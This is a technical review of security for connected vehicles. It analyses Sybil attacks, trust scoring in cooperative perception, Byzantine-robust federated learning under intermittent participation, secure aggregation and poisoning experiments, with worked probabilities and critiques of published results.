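Revoking a known attacker's certificates protects other cars only once they learn of the revocation. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* points out that a car can enter and leave the range of a compromised neighbour before that happens. The paper suggests shorter certificate lifetimes, faster distribution or live blocklists from roadside units, and says that these changes belong in the credential system, outside any detector. Its own detector partly compensates for the delay by looking for suspicious movement that continues after a car changes its pseudonym. However, anyone who can recognise a car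 by its movement after such a change can also track it, which pseudonyms are meant to prevent.

The simplest way to carry a vehicle's reputation from one pseudonym to the next relies on the authorities, which can already link pseudonyms to vehicles when they investigate misbehaviour. They could collect reports about each pseudonym, compute a score for the vehicle behind it and write this score into its next certificates. This would reduce privacy, because the authorities would have to link pseudonyms to vehicles all the time, even for honest drivers, and the reports would reveal where each car was and when. In the American design, organisations that work separately to prevent tracking would have to cooperate routinely.

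The score can also identify a car. Suppose that 50 cars change names at the same moment and that each certificate shows one of 100 equally common scores. The chance that none of the other 49 cars shares a given car's score is $0.99^{49}$, or 61%, so an observer could often match the old name to the new one.

Cryptographic credentials can reduce this leak by letting a car prove that its score is above a threshold without revealing the score or its identity. If 99% of cars can give this proof, the proof reveals almost nothing about a car that gives it. But a car that can't give it has a 61% chance of being the only such car among the 50. That car may belong to an attacker or to an honest driver with a faulty sensor. The scheme must also prevent owners from leaving bad reports out of their cars' scores.

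### One attacker, twenty neighbours

Xu and colleagues consider four variants of the Sybil attack, in which one car poses as several. One simulates a traffic jam, two overload neighbours with messages, and one replays recorded data to disrupt how neighbours track other cars. The American design allows a car 20 simultaneously valid certificates, so an attacker could outvote 19 honest neighbours.

Recommendations make the problem of invented cars worse, because these cars can vouch for one another. Attackers can also manipulate other common inputs to trust scores. Voon and colleagues describe familiarity, the share of a car's neighbours that another car also has, and interaction frequency, the share of the first car's interactions that are with the other car. An attacker can raise its familiarity by inventing common neighbours and its interaction frequency by sending more messages. *Security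 and Trust Management in the Internet of Vehicles (IoV)* also lists the length of an interaction as a reason for more trust, which favours an attacker who follows its victim over an honest car coming the other way.

An attacker cannot easily fake its number of radios. Xu and colleagues assume that a single radio chip sends all the messages, so invented cars that are supposedly spread along a road all transmit from the same place. A receiver with several antennas could in principle detect this, although reflections from lorries and buildings make the direction of a signal uncertain.

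Roadside units can compare routes over a longer time. In *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026), each vehicle signs its trajectory, roadside units verify the signature, and the authority that assigned the pseudonyms learns of any suspected offenders. The signature prevents an attacker from passing off another car's route as its own. But an attacker with several certificates can sign several routes, so the system still has to judge whether those routes belong to separate cars.

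The survey *Smart Car Privacy* (2025) describes a related idea, in which roadside units issue time-stamped certificates to passing cars. Separate cars are unlikely to pass several units at the same times, so names with matching stamps probably belong to one vehicle. But a car travelling at 30 m/s takes 67 seconds to pass three units spaced 1 km apart, and a fake traffic jam can cause harm well before then. Honest cars that drive close together will also have similar stamps.

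### Drawing partners at random

Instead of building up a record, a car can test its neighbours afresh in every frame. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, designed ROBOSAC to do this for intermediate fusion:

1. The ego vehicle detects objects from its own data alone.
2. It picks $s$ neighbours at random, fuses their feature maps with its own and detects objects again.
3. It matches the boxes in the two results and measures how much they differ.
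4. If the difference is small enough, it uses the fused result. Otherwise it draws again. After $N$ failed draws, it falls back on its own data.

Let $\eta$ be the share of attackers among the neighbours. Li and colleagues give the probability of at least one draw without attackers as

$$p = 1 - \big[1 - (1-\eta)^s\big]^N.$$

For $\eta = 0.2$ and $s = 3$, seven draws should be enough for a 99% chance.

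The formula slightly overestimates the chance of drawing a clean group when numbers are small, because it treats each pick as if the previous one had gone back into the pool. With one attacker among five neighbours, only four of the ten possible groups of three are clean, so the chance per draw is 40%, while the formula gives 51%. The table compares the exact probabilities with the success rates that Li and colleagues measured. By the formula, every row should reach at least 99%.

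| Attackers among five neighbours | Honest partners wanted | Draws allowed | Exact probability | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 97.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 86.6% | 89% |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 86.5% | 86% |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 94.2% | 97% |

It would take 21 draws to have a 99% chance of finding all four honest neighbours in the second row. Each draw takes 27 milliseconds on the graphics card used in the tests, so 21 draws take 0.57 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 17 m.

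ROBOSAC works well against attacks that disrupt perception of the whole scene. In a simulated scene with one attacker among five neighbours, average precision at an overlap of 0.5 fell to 39.7% without a defence, below the 63.5% that the ego vehicle achieved alone. ROBOSAC raised it to 77.3% with at most seven draws, compared with the 81.3% that five honest neighbours would have given.

The method is slower when the neighbours change, because the car has to repeat the test in every frame instead of identifying a clean set of partners once and keeping it. The rate falls from 36.8 frames a second to 14.2. The car also needs to know the share of attackers to choose $s$. ROBOSAC can estimate this share by trusting everyone at first and then trying smaller groups, which took about 8 draws in total with one attacker among five neighbours and 59 with four. The estimate goes out of date when the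 neighbours change.

The method needs $s$ honest neighbours and an ego vehicle whose own view is correct, but it doesn't need an honest majority. With four attackers among five neighbours, it found the honest one after 4.7 draws on average. When sparse traffic leaves only one neighbour, the ego vehicle can only accept or reject that neighbour's data.

A vehicle's own view is a poor guide to whether it should trust a neighbour, because an honest neighbour looks more suspicious the more it adds to that view. Suppose the vehicle sees six cars and the neighbour reports six more hidden behind a building. Half of the bounding boxes in the fused result are new, whether the hidden cars are real or invented.

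Li and colleagues also assume that an attack changes the output noticeably. They wrote in 2023 that they knew of no attack subtle enough to avoid this, but the later attacks that insert or remove a single object do avoid it.

### What a neighbour should have seen

MATE builds a record with the beta model but derives the checks from shared perception. Each vehicle or roadside sensor sends a central computer its position, the objects it is tracking and an estimate of the area it can see. The computer merges the tracks and compares each participant's report with what that participant should have seen, so a car loses no trust for missing an object that was blocked from its view.

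Each check has a value $v$ between 0 and 1 and a confidence $c$, and adds $cv$ to $\alpha$ and $c(1-v)$ to $\beta$. Ten checks with $v = 0.9$ and $c = 0.8$ therefore give a newcomer a trust score of 0.82, compared with 0.92 for ten perfect checks. MATE also rates the objects, and agreement with a distrusted participant counts for less. Trusted participants have more influence on the fused picture.

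Hallyburton and Pajic tested this in the CARLA simulator at intersections with four participants, some of them fixed sensors. Their error measure combined wrong positions, missing objects and false objects. MATE removed 94% of the error the attack added when one participant reported false objects, and 76% on average when two of the four were compromised. MATE therefore did not need a strict honest majority in this test, but Hallyburton and Pajic warn that attackers who agree on the same false object would be harder to identify.

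MATE has no fixed minimum number of honest vehicles, but it needs at least two participants whose views overlap, an object in the overlap, and a central computer that everyone can trust. Hallyburton and Pajic say the model is ineffective with few participants, because a single participant's report cannot show whether an object exists. On an empty road, an unknown vehicle would stay near its starting trust score. The computer could give fixed sensors a high initial score so that they outweigh unknown vehicles, but someone has to justify that score by other means.

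### When the ego vehicle may be wrong too

ROBOSAC fails if the ego vehicle's own view is false, so Yu and colleagues instead compare each frame with the last trusted one. If the two differ too much, the ego vehicle divides all the vehicles, itself included, into two groups and fuses each group's data separately. If a group's result resembles the trusted frame, each member gets a credit. A vehicle that attacks every time and visibly alters the result never earns a credit.

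The credits also reveal how many attackers there are. Each attacker has a one in two chance of not being in a given random group, so a group escapes all $k$ attackers with a probability of about $2^{-k}$. If a share $\eta$ of the checks succeeds (here $\eta$ no longer means the share of attackers), the estimate is

$$k \approx \log_2\frac{1}{\eta}.$$

For instance, one success in eight suggests three attackers. In later frames, the car puts the most suspicious vehicles in one group and the rest in the other, until a statistical test indicates the estimate has settled.

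With five vehicles in simulation, this took an average of 2.5 extra fusions per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC when it looks for every honest partner. The method identified all the attackers, usually within two to five frames, but with two attackers among the five vehicles it also misclassified 6% of the honest ones. In one test, an attack reduced average precision from 80.7% to 17.0%, and the defence brought it back to 68.9%, while a vehicle without partners scored 56.4%. The abstract's figures of 79.4 to 86.9% are the share of lost precision that the defence recovered, not the resulting precision.

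Besides a correct first frame, the method needs at least one honest vehicle and a set of attackers that does not change. The published pseudocode stops checking once it has identified the attackers. A car that joins or starts lying after that would go unchecked unless the system restarts the process, so the method suits a fixed group of vehicles better than street traffic.

The method also slows down in larger groups. Its estimate took about 100 frames to settle with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At ten frames a second, that is about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds, so an oncoming car may be gone before the estimate settles. In the meantime, the receiving car can still work with vehicles that have already earned credits. If it has only one neighbour, each group contains one vehicle, and the receiving car can at best choose the view that fits the previous frame. This protects it from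 a crude attack but gives it little basis for trusting a new report about a place it cannot see.

### Turning the score against an honest car

Trust scores give attackers a new target. In TrustFlip, an attack by Liu and colleagues, an object visible only from some directions makes honest vehicles contradict each other. The attack requires no compromised vehicle and no false message. The defence treats the victim as untrustworthy, even though the victim truthfully reports that nothing is there. The attacker needs full knowledge of the perception model and the defence to design the object, but on the road needs only the street layout and the approximate positions of the cars.

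The attack also worked on defences other than MATE. In simulation, MADE flagged the victim in 52.1% of frames, up from 9.9% without an attack, while ROBOSAC was barely affected.

The paper's reported loss of up to six percentage points of average precision comes from a test of LUCIA. LUCIA flagged the victim in 32.9% of frames in that test, hardly more than the 31.7% without an attack, so excluding the victim outright cannot explain much of the loss. Smaller shifts in the vehicles' weights probably contributed, and the object itself may have too. The attack succeeded most often against MATE, where precision fell by 4.2 points.

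An experiment without the object gives a better idea of the harm false distrust can do. Leaving the victim out of every frame lowered average precision by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the model. An individual driver could lose nothing, or could lose the only warning about a hidden pedestrian.

Liu and colleagues also recorded hand-built, full-size prototypes with a real lidar on a closed road. The prototypes affected the detector as intended, but all the vehicles were stationary, and nobody tested the whole attack in moving traffic.

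The countermeasure, TrustReflect, has each vehicle apply the defence to its own perception before it sends anything. The vehicle marks the places where its result looks doubtful, and receivers ignore those places when they compute trust. This needs one extra message field and no retraining. TrustReflect reduced the attack's success rate against MATE from 87.8% to 28.6% in simulation and from 55.2% to 24.6% on real recordings. Against CAD, the defence that compares maps of free and occupied space, it reduced the success rate from about 50% to below 1%.

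A vehicle can now report uncertainty without losing reputation, but a compromised vehicle could use this to withhold data. It could mark the area where it detects a pedestrian as uncertain, and receivers would then leave its data about the pedestrian out of the fusion without lowering its score. It could not insert a false car this way, because receivers would also ignore its data about that area. The paper's threat model does not cover deliberate withholding.

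### Roadside units and secure hardware

If ten seconds is too short for a car to establish whether an unfamiliar vehicle is trustworthy, the car could rely on a source already known to be trustworthy, such as a roadside unit. The unit stays in one place, its operator is known, and technicians can compare its data with a surveyed map of the site. It can also distribute blocklists, and if it has a camera or lidar, it can provide data that contradicts false reports about the area it covers. One reliable unit at a junction helps most in sparse traffic, when few cars nearby are sending truthful reports.

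The main limitation of roadside units is their coverage. If each of Europe's roughly 3,000 units served 600 m of road, they would cover 1,800 km, a tiny part of Europe's road network. A unit that only has a radio can pass on messages but cannot check whether they are true. Roadside units can also fail or be attacked, and a car that always relied on their messages would then make errors every time it passed the affected junction.

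A sealed hardware module in the car can keep private keys from being copied to other devices, and it could refuse to use more than one certificate at a time. This would remove most of the benefit of holding 20 valid names, as long as nobody breaks into the module. The hardware can also attest which software is running, so neighbouring vehicles can check that an approved program processed the data. If the protection extends from the sensor to the signature, it can show that nobody changed the data in between.

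Hardware checks cannot show that a sensor measured the world correctly. The victim of TrustFlip and the neighbours that contradict it could all pass every check. A knock in a car park can cause a similar problem. If it turns a lidar by two degrees, an object 50 m away appears about 1.7 m to the side, and the hardware module signs that position with a valid key and approved software. To find the error, another observer has to see the same object from a different place, so even a car with perfect hardware depends on an honest neighbour nearby.

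## Training a shared model while vehicles come and go

A false contribution to a jointly trained model can affect every car that installs the model, while a false report about a hidden pedestrian affects only the cars in radio range. Federated learning uses contributions from whichever vehicles are available, and the mathematical guarantees against false contributions depend on which vehicles take part.

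### One round of joint training

Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, describe how vehicles could jointly train a model that recognises from camera images whether a road is dry, wet or icy. One round has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the registered vehicles at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each vehicle trains the model on its own images. The labels could come from driver feedback or annotation tools.
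3. The vehicle returns its version over an encrypted connection, which it opens with its current pseudonym certificate.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the result is the starting point for the next round.

If $x_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$, written as a long list of numbers, and $u_i$ is the change that vehicle $i$ sends, averaging over $n$ vehicles gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i.$$

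One of the networks that Liu and Papadimitratos tested takes up about 43 MB. A car that passes a roadside unit in 20 seconds would need about 17 Mbit/s for the whole pass to upload it, which leaves no time to receive the model or train it. Cars can use the cellular network instead, but they can still drop out when they enter tunnels or park. The set of vehicles that take part in a given round, called the active set, therefore keeps changing in size and membership.

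### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Averaging lets a single dishonest vehicle change the result by any amount. Suppose five vehicles each propose a change to the same model parameter. The four honest vehicles send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the attacker sends −20. The average is −3.16, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. Researchers call a participant that may send arbitrary or malicious updates a Byzantine client. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that tolerates a limited share of such clients.

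The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each of the model's numbers separately, which is 1.0 in the example. The trimmed mean removes a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. Removing one from each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which also gives 1.0.

Krum compares whole updates. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates, where $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients it should withstand. It keeps only the update with the smallest total. In the example with $f=1$, the values 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the smallest total at 0.02, while −20 has a total of about 878.

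Each rule has a breaking point. The median needs an honest majority. The trimmed mean must remove at least as many values from each end as there are attackers. With two attackers at −20 and three honest values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, removing one from each end gives about −6. Krum's usual condition is

$$n \ge 2f + 3.$$

Under this condition, Krum compares each update with at least $f+1$ others. Only $f-1$ of these can be other malicious updates, so a malicious update cannot get a good score unless it is also close to some honest ones.

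In all three cases, $n$ and $f$ count the updates in one round, not the vehicles in the fleet. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that attackers can control the result once a round contains more of them than the rule tolerates. If the server picked one vehicle per round from a fleet with 10% attackers, the chance of 100 rounds without an attacker would be $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000.

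### A safe fleet can produce an unsafe round

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* includes robust aggregation in its design and identifies the remaining risk as losing the honest majority if an attack compromises too large a fraction of the fleet. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, show that the compromised fraction can exceed the limit in a particular round even when it is well below the limit across the fleet, because a small random group may differ greatly from the fleet.

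If a share $q$ of a large fleet is malicious and $k$ vehicles join at random, the chance that at least half of them are malicious is

$$P = \sum_{i \ge k/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i} q^i (1-q)^{k-i}.$$

The chance that this happens at least once in $W$ independent rounds is $1-(1-P)^W$. If 10% of the fleet are attackers and the active set has five vehicles, $P$ is about 0.0086, and the chance of at least one malicious majority over 100 rounds is 58%. The table gives the results for larger active sets with the same share of attackers.

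| Active set | At least half malicious, per round | At least once in 100 rounds | Krum's condition fails, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86% | 58% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 0.16% | 15% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.0007% | 0.07% | 0.006% |
| 50 | about 1 in $10^{12}$ | about 1 in $10^{10}$ | about 1 in $10^{11}$ |

Krum's condition fails more often because an active set of five vehicles allows only one attacker. With 50 vehicles, failure by chance alone is no longer a practical concern.

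The number of vehicles needed depends heavily on the share of attackers. In Liu and Papadimitratos's experiments, 30 of 100 vehicles are malicious, and the server draws 20 of the 100 per round. Before any defence excludes vehicles, at least half of those drawn are malicious in about 3% of rounds. There is about an 85% chance that this happens at least once in the 60 rounds of training.

An unsafe round does not necessarily ruin the model, because the attackers still have to send values that do damage, and later honest rounds may repair it. Maric and Abbas therefore use the term "exposure" to mean that the conditions behind the guarantee no longer hold. They simulated 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, with the median as the aggregation rule. When 30% of the clients joined each round, the model's squared error fell below 0.001. When only 3% joined, six on average, the error stalled at about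 0.01. The model was less accurate but did not collapse, and some of the difference may come from having fewer honest updates to combine, since the paper reports no run with few clients and no attackers.

The paper's headline figure of over 21% is the chance that at least a third of the participants in a round are malicious when 2% of clients join. The median fails once half are malicious, and the same formula puts the chance of that at only about 10%.

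Maric and Abbas model networks that include satellite links, not road traffic, and warn that participation in such networks is correlated because orbits and weather determine who can connect. Vehicles probably join in groups too. For example, 20 delivery vans with the same compromised software might leave a depot together at 5 a.m., when few other vehicles are on the road. The formula that assumes clients join independently would then greatly underestimate the risk. Unsafe rounds would also tend to follow one another, with no safe rounds in between to undo the damage.

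### Attackers who choose when to join

The calculation so far assumes that attackers and honest vehicles are equally likely to take part. If attackers join with probability $p_B$ and honest vehicles with probability $p_H$, Maric and Abbas give the expected share of attackers among the participants as

$$q_{\text{active}} = \frac{q\,p_B}{q\,p_B + (1-q)\,p_H}.$$

Suppose the fleet has 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them malicious. If the attackers always join and each honest vehicle joins 20% of the time, each round has 100 attackers and about 180 honest participants. Attackers make up about 36% of the participants, compared with 10% of the fleet. If the server drew five participants at random, at least three would be malicious in about a quarter of rounds.

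When honest vehicles join less than 11% of the time, the attackers outnumber them on average. A larger active set then makes a malicious majority more likely. Staying online requires no break-in beyond the original one, so attackers can gain influence this way with little extra effort. They could also stay silent until a round with few participants, which would leave them with an inconspicuous record.

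### When honest updates look abnormal

Robust aggregation works best when honest vehicles send similar updates, but their data differ with where and when they drive. Allouah and colleagues use a definition that shows how much this matters. Let $A$ be the aggregation rule, $w_1,\dots,w_n$ the updates, $S$ any group of $n-f$ of them, and $\bar w_S$ that group's average. The rule is robust with constant $\kappa$ if

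$$\|A(w_1,\dots,w_n) - \bar w_S\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|w_i-\bar w_S\|^2.$$

The honest vehicles are one such group. For them, the left side is the squared error of the result, and the right side is proportional to the squared differences between their updates. If the updates lie three times as far apart, the definition allows nine times as much squared error. Longer training does not solve this. Allouah and colleagues prove a convergence result in which part of the error comes from differences between the honest vehicles' data and remains however many rounds follow.

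Suppose three city cars send updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, a car that has just driven over an icy pass sends 5, and an attacker sends 2. Any rule that removes the most unusual value will discard the mountain car's update, which holds the only information about ice, and keep the attacker's. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing such rules, offers a partial remedy: methods that make the updates more alike before aggregation. One of these, nearest-neighbour mixing, averages each update with those closest to it. This makes honest updates less likely to be treated as outliers, but it also dilutes what the mountain car learned.

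Some defences assume the opposite, that malicious updates resemble one another more than honest ones do. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (Mia and Amini, 2025) compared 14 aggregation rules by training a traffic-light classifier across 20 clients whose data differed. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 99.74% accuracy and FoolsGold only 51.20%. As published, Liu and Papadimitratos's defence always splits the updates into two groups and treats the more tightly packed one as malicious, so it would also discard honest updates in a round without attackers.

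### Privacy hides the updates the server has to inspect

Vehicles send only updates, not the data behind them, but *DisAgg* (2026) notes that even a server that follows the rules can inspect each update and potentially infer private information. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates.

A small example shows how. Three cars want to add up 3, 5 and 4. Each pair of cars agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its value and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 7 for cars 1 and 2, 2 for cars 1 and 3, and −6 for cars 2 and 3, the cars send

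$$3+7+2 = 12, \qquad 5-7-6 = -8, \qquad 4-2+6 = 8.$$

The total is 12, the same as $3+5+4$, but none of the three numbers reveals what its sender started with.

The server cannot find the median of 3, 5 and 4 from their sum. If car 3 used −100 instead of 4, the total would be −92, and the server could see that something was wrong but not which car caused it. According to *FORTA* (2025), "Byzantine resilience requires visibility into updates, while privacy demands that updates remain hidden." *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says it is unclear whether the median, trimmed mean or multi-Krum (a variant of Krum) can work with existing secure aggregation methods, which mainly compute sums and averages.

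A departing vehicle can also corrupt the sum. If car 2 drives into a tunnel before it sends its value, the other two values add up to 20 instead of 7, because the random numbers they shared with car 2 no longer cancel. According to *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026), some protocols provide privacy and tolerate such dropouts but do not protect against Byzantine clients. Privacy also suffers when few cars take part. With only two cars in a round, either could subtract its own contribution from the sum and learn the other's.

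Cryptographic methods can compare updates without revealing them, but they slow training and require more communication. Mia and Amini ran FLTrust, a rule that checks each update against one from the server, under multiparty computation, in which several computers calculate a result without seeing one another's inputs. Fifty rounds took 14 hours, while plain averaging under the same protection took four. FLTrust also needed 14 times as many communications.

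A compromise with less overhead is to sum updates secretly within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group sums. But one attacker can spoil its group's sum. If 10% of vehicles are attackers, 41% of groups of five contain at least one. For groups of seven, 52% do, so most of the sums would be unreliable.

### Poisoning experiments with vehicles' data

Researchers have used real road images and simulated V2X messages to test attacks on joint training, but in all of the following experiments the training ran on ordinary computers.

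Liu and Papadimitratos used a dataset of a million real images from vehicle-mounted cameras to test an attack in which malicious vehicles labelled water-covered roads as dry. With plain averaging, the attack reduced the share of water-covered roads that the model recognised from 72.3% to 44.9%, and raised the share it mistook for dry roads from 5.8% to 30.9%. Overall accuracy fell less, from 85.3% to 72.8%. They report that their defence restores performance to about the level without an attack.

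In Mia and Amini's traffic-light experiments, five of the 20 clients were malicious. The median and the trimmed mean lost at most 1.2 percentage points under any of the seven attacks. Krum fell from 98.4% to 84.3% under an attack designed against it. Plain averaging held up well against six of the attacks but dropped to 51.3% when attackers greatly enlarged their updates, so robust rules mainly help against a few severe attacks. The paper does not mention clients dropping out, which would have made the test harder.

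In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) trained a shared model without a server. Ninety-four simulated vehicles trained a detector for message flooding on VeReMi Extension data and averaged their models with those of their current neighbours. A vehicle that trained alone on unaltered data missed 23% of malicious messages. When an attacker relabelled all malicious samples as benign on 25 of the jointly trained vehicles, the shared detector missed about 55%, and with 70 such vehicles it missed about 85%. The results were almost the same whether the attacker chose the vehicles with the most neighbours, the largest connected groups or the longest time in contact with others.

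Demir and colleagues also tested a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model accept a malicious message. When a vehicle trains alone, tampering with about a tenth of its data makes the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. In joint training, the attacker needs 70 vehicles to reach an average success rate of 90% across the network, and with ten vehicles the average is just over 20%. They conclude that joint training provides substantial resilience.

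This comparison makes joint training look safer than it is, because a backdoor in a vehicle that trains alone affects only that vehicle. If all 94 vehicles trained alone and an attacker compromised ten of them, the backdoor would work about 11% of the time on average across the network, assuming the others behaved like the vehicle in the test. With joint training, compromising the same ten vehicles raises this to about 20%, although some of that may be ordinary detection errors. Joint training weakens the backdoor in the compromised vehicles but also spreads it to the rest.

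One defence against false labels groups similar samples and removes those whose label does not fit the group. It catches 78% of the poisoned samples but also removes 27% of the clean ones. Since 443 of the 1,582 samples were poisoned, nearly half of what it removes is clean. Even so, the defence improved the detection of malicious messages by 23% on average, and a statistical filter against backdoors improved it by 38%. The grouping method used information about the labels from before the attack, which a real vehicle might not have.

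A clean-label attack is harder to detect because every label stays correct. The attacker changes the content of some benign training samples so that they resemble attacks, and the model learns to treat such content as benign. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering a tenth of the benign samples in each compromised vehicle. The attack became more successful as more vehicles were compromised, while accuracy on unaltered data hardly changed. A defence that looks for samples whose content does not match their label kept the attack's success low.

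Sagduyu and colleagues then treat attack and defence as a game. Let $r_A$ be the attack's success rate without the defence and $r_D$ its success rate with it, and let $c_A$ and $c_D$ be the costs of attacking and defending. If an attack pays only when there is no defence, and the defence costs less than the harm it prevents, neither side has a fixed best choice. In equilibrium, they attack and defend with the probabilities

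$$p_A = \frac{c_D}{r_A - r_D}, \qquad p_D = \frac{r_A - c_A}{r_A - r_D}.$$

For example, with $r_A = 0.8$, $r_D = 0.2$, $c_A = 0.5$ and $c_D = 0.15$, the attacker attacks 25% of the time and the defender defends 50% of the time. Because the attack probability does not depend on the attacker's cost, raising that cost somewhat reduces defence but not attacks. Lowering the defender's cost does reduce attacks. The model assumes that both sides know all four numbers, which is doubtful for a fleet whose membership keeps changing. It also includes only one kind of attack, which the attacker cannot adapt to the defence.

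In both papers, the defence runs on each vehicle's own data before training. This helps if an attacker has fed false data to an honest vehicle, but an attacker who controls the vehicle's software can switch the defence off.

*Secure Cluster-Based Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (HaghighiFard and Coleri, 2025) assigns the defence to cluster heads and a central server rather than to each vehicle. Each cluster head combines the updates from the vehicles in its cluster and sends the result to the server. The head also checks the size and direction of each update and keeps a record of each vehicle's accuracy, participation and past anomalies. The server compares clusters to find heads that submit false results.

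When 20% of participants were attackers, accuracy stayed within 2 to 3 points of the 95% the system reached without an attack, while other defences lost up to 17 points. The simulated vehicles moved at 10 to 35 m/s, so clusters did change. But the learning task was recognising handwritten digits, there were only 25 or 50 vehicles, and the attackers sent crude updates from the first round without adapting to the defence.

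One of the checks is also questionable in small clusters. It blocks a vehicle if the size of its update is at least three standard deviations from the mean. In a group of fewer than ten, no value can be that far from the mean, because an outlier also increases the standard deviation. If cluster heads calculate the mean and standard deviation over their own members, as the published algorithm implies, the check cannot block any vehicle in a cluster of nine. This may help explain why the defence that relied on this kind of check alone performed worst.

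### Where movement helps

Movement can also help joint training. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Mobility Accelerates Learning*, studied a system where several local servers each train with the vehicles nearby and a central server combines the results. If vehicles never moved, a server in the mountains would train mostly on snow scenes and one in the city mostly on traffic jams. Moving vehicles bring their data to new servers and mix the local models. Chen and colleagues prove that this speeds up learning when data differ between areas, and that faster vehicles help more. In simulation, mobility raised accuracy by up to 15.1% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images of objects such as cars and animals.

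The abstract doesn't mention attackers, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if there were some. More similar data in each area should make honest updates more alike, which would help robust aggregation. But a compromised car that moves through ten areas can poison ten local models instead of one. A fast car may also leave before it finishes a round, so higher speeds could mix the data better but reduce the number of participants.

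### What a server can do about thin rounds

The simplest remedy is to wait until enough vehicles have joined. Allouah and colleagues derive a formula for a sufficient number. If 10% of vehicles are attackers, it gives 21 vehicles per round for 99% confidence that none of 100 rounds has a malicious majority. The formula is conservative, and an exact calculation gives 13. Both figures assume random participation and a known upper limit on the share of attackers.

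Maric and Abbas tested a minimum of eight participants per round in their simulation, which averaged six. The error then fell smoothly, but training was much slower because only about one round in four had enough participants. Eight is also a low minimum when 15% of clients are malicious, because about 2% of groups of eight would still be at least half malicious. Storing updates until eight had arrived restored most of the speed. In a vehicular network, however, the server would have to avoid counting the same car twice under two pseudonyms, and the older updates would be based on an outdated version of the model.

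Waiting for more participants makes a malicious majority less likely to arise by chance, but it does not protect against attackers who are always online and therefore join first. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that when most participants in a round are malicious, no rule can reliably tell honest from malicious updates using that round alone. The server then needs information from earlier rounds or a limit on how much one round can change the model. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) proposes such a limit. According to Allouah and colleagues, however, its analysis relies on occasional rounds in which every client takes part, which a vehicle fleet will hardly ever have.

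A record of past participation could reveal attackers who are always present. Maric and Abbas suggest limiting the weight of clients that join unusually often. HaghighiFard and Coleri instead give frequent contributors a higher score, because regular participation suggests a good connection and reliable hardware. Both ideas are reasonable, but the first would reduce the influence of an attacker that is always online and the second would increase it. The same is true of an honest taxi that drives all day, so frequency alone is weak evidence of honesty.

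Records of detected poisoning are more informative. Liu and Papadimitratos give each vehicle a rating that falls faster with each consecutive detection, and three in a row exclude it. The server then subtracts all of the vehicle's past updates from the model. But when the server picks a fifth of the fleet each round, a vehicle takes part in three rounds out of 15 on average, so an attacker has time to do damage before it is excluded. The server must also recognise a vehicle after it changes its pseudonym, as with trust scores between neighbouring cars. Their scheme lets the server link a vehicle's contributions within one training run but not between runs, so an excluded attacker could start the next run with a clean record.

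Maric and Abbas also suggested adapting the trimmed mean to the size of the round, but did not simulate it. If a fraction $q$ of all vehicles are attackers, their share among $k$ active vehicles has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{q(1-q)/k}$. With 10% attackers and 50 active vehicles, this is 4.2 percentage points. To allow for three standard deviations above the mean, or 23% attackers, the server would remove 12 values from each end and average the remaining 26. With five vehicles, the same margin requires allowing for 50% attackers. The server can remove at most two values from each end, which leaves only the median, and that fails when three of the five vehicles are malicious. Heavier trimming also discards more honest data, including the update from the only car that drove on ice.

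## How one error reaches driving decisions and other vehicles

A poisoned model or a false feature map affects traffic only if it changes how a car drives. Several steps lie between the fused picture of the surroundings and the brakes, and each can shrink or enlarge an error. The car's reaction then changes the traffic around it and what other vehicles measure and report.

### From a box to the brakes

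Most research systems divide driving into modules. Perception draws boxes around objects in each frame. Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one path per object and smooths each path with a filter. Prediction extends each path a few seconds ahead, and planning compares the predicted paths with the car's route to decide whether to brake.

A score on single frames measures only perception. Suppose a car 2 m wide is in the next lane, and its detected bounding box slips half a metre sideways. The overlap ratio is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, so a test with the common threshold of 0.5 still counts the detection as correct, and average precision at that threshold doesn't change. But if the slip builds up over three frames at ten frames a second, the car seems to move sideways at 0.5/0.3 = 1.7 m/s. A predictor that extends this movement for two seconds places the car another 3.3 m to the side,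 almost a full lane, and the planner brakes for a lane change that isn't happening.

If the predictor instead smooths the positions by fitting a straight line through the last 20 frames, the same three false positions produce a sideways speed of only 0.13 m/s, or 0.27 m in two seconds. But when a real car starts to cut in at 1 m/s, its estimated speed after three frames is only 0.08 m/s, so it also looks harmless.

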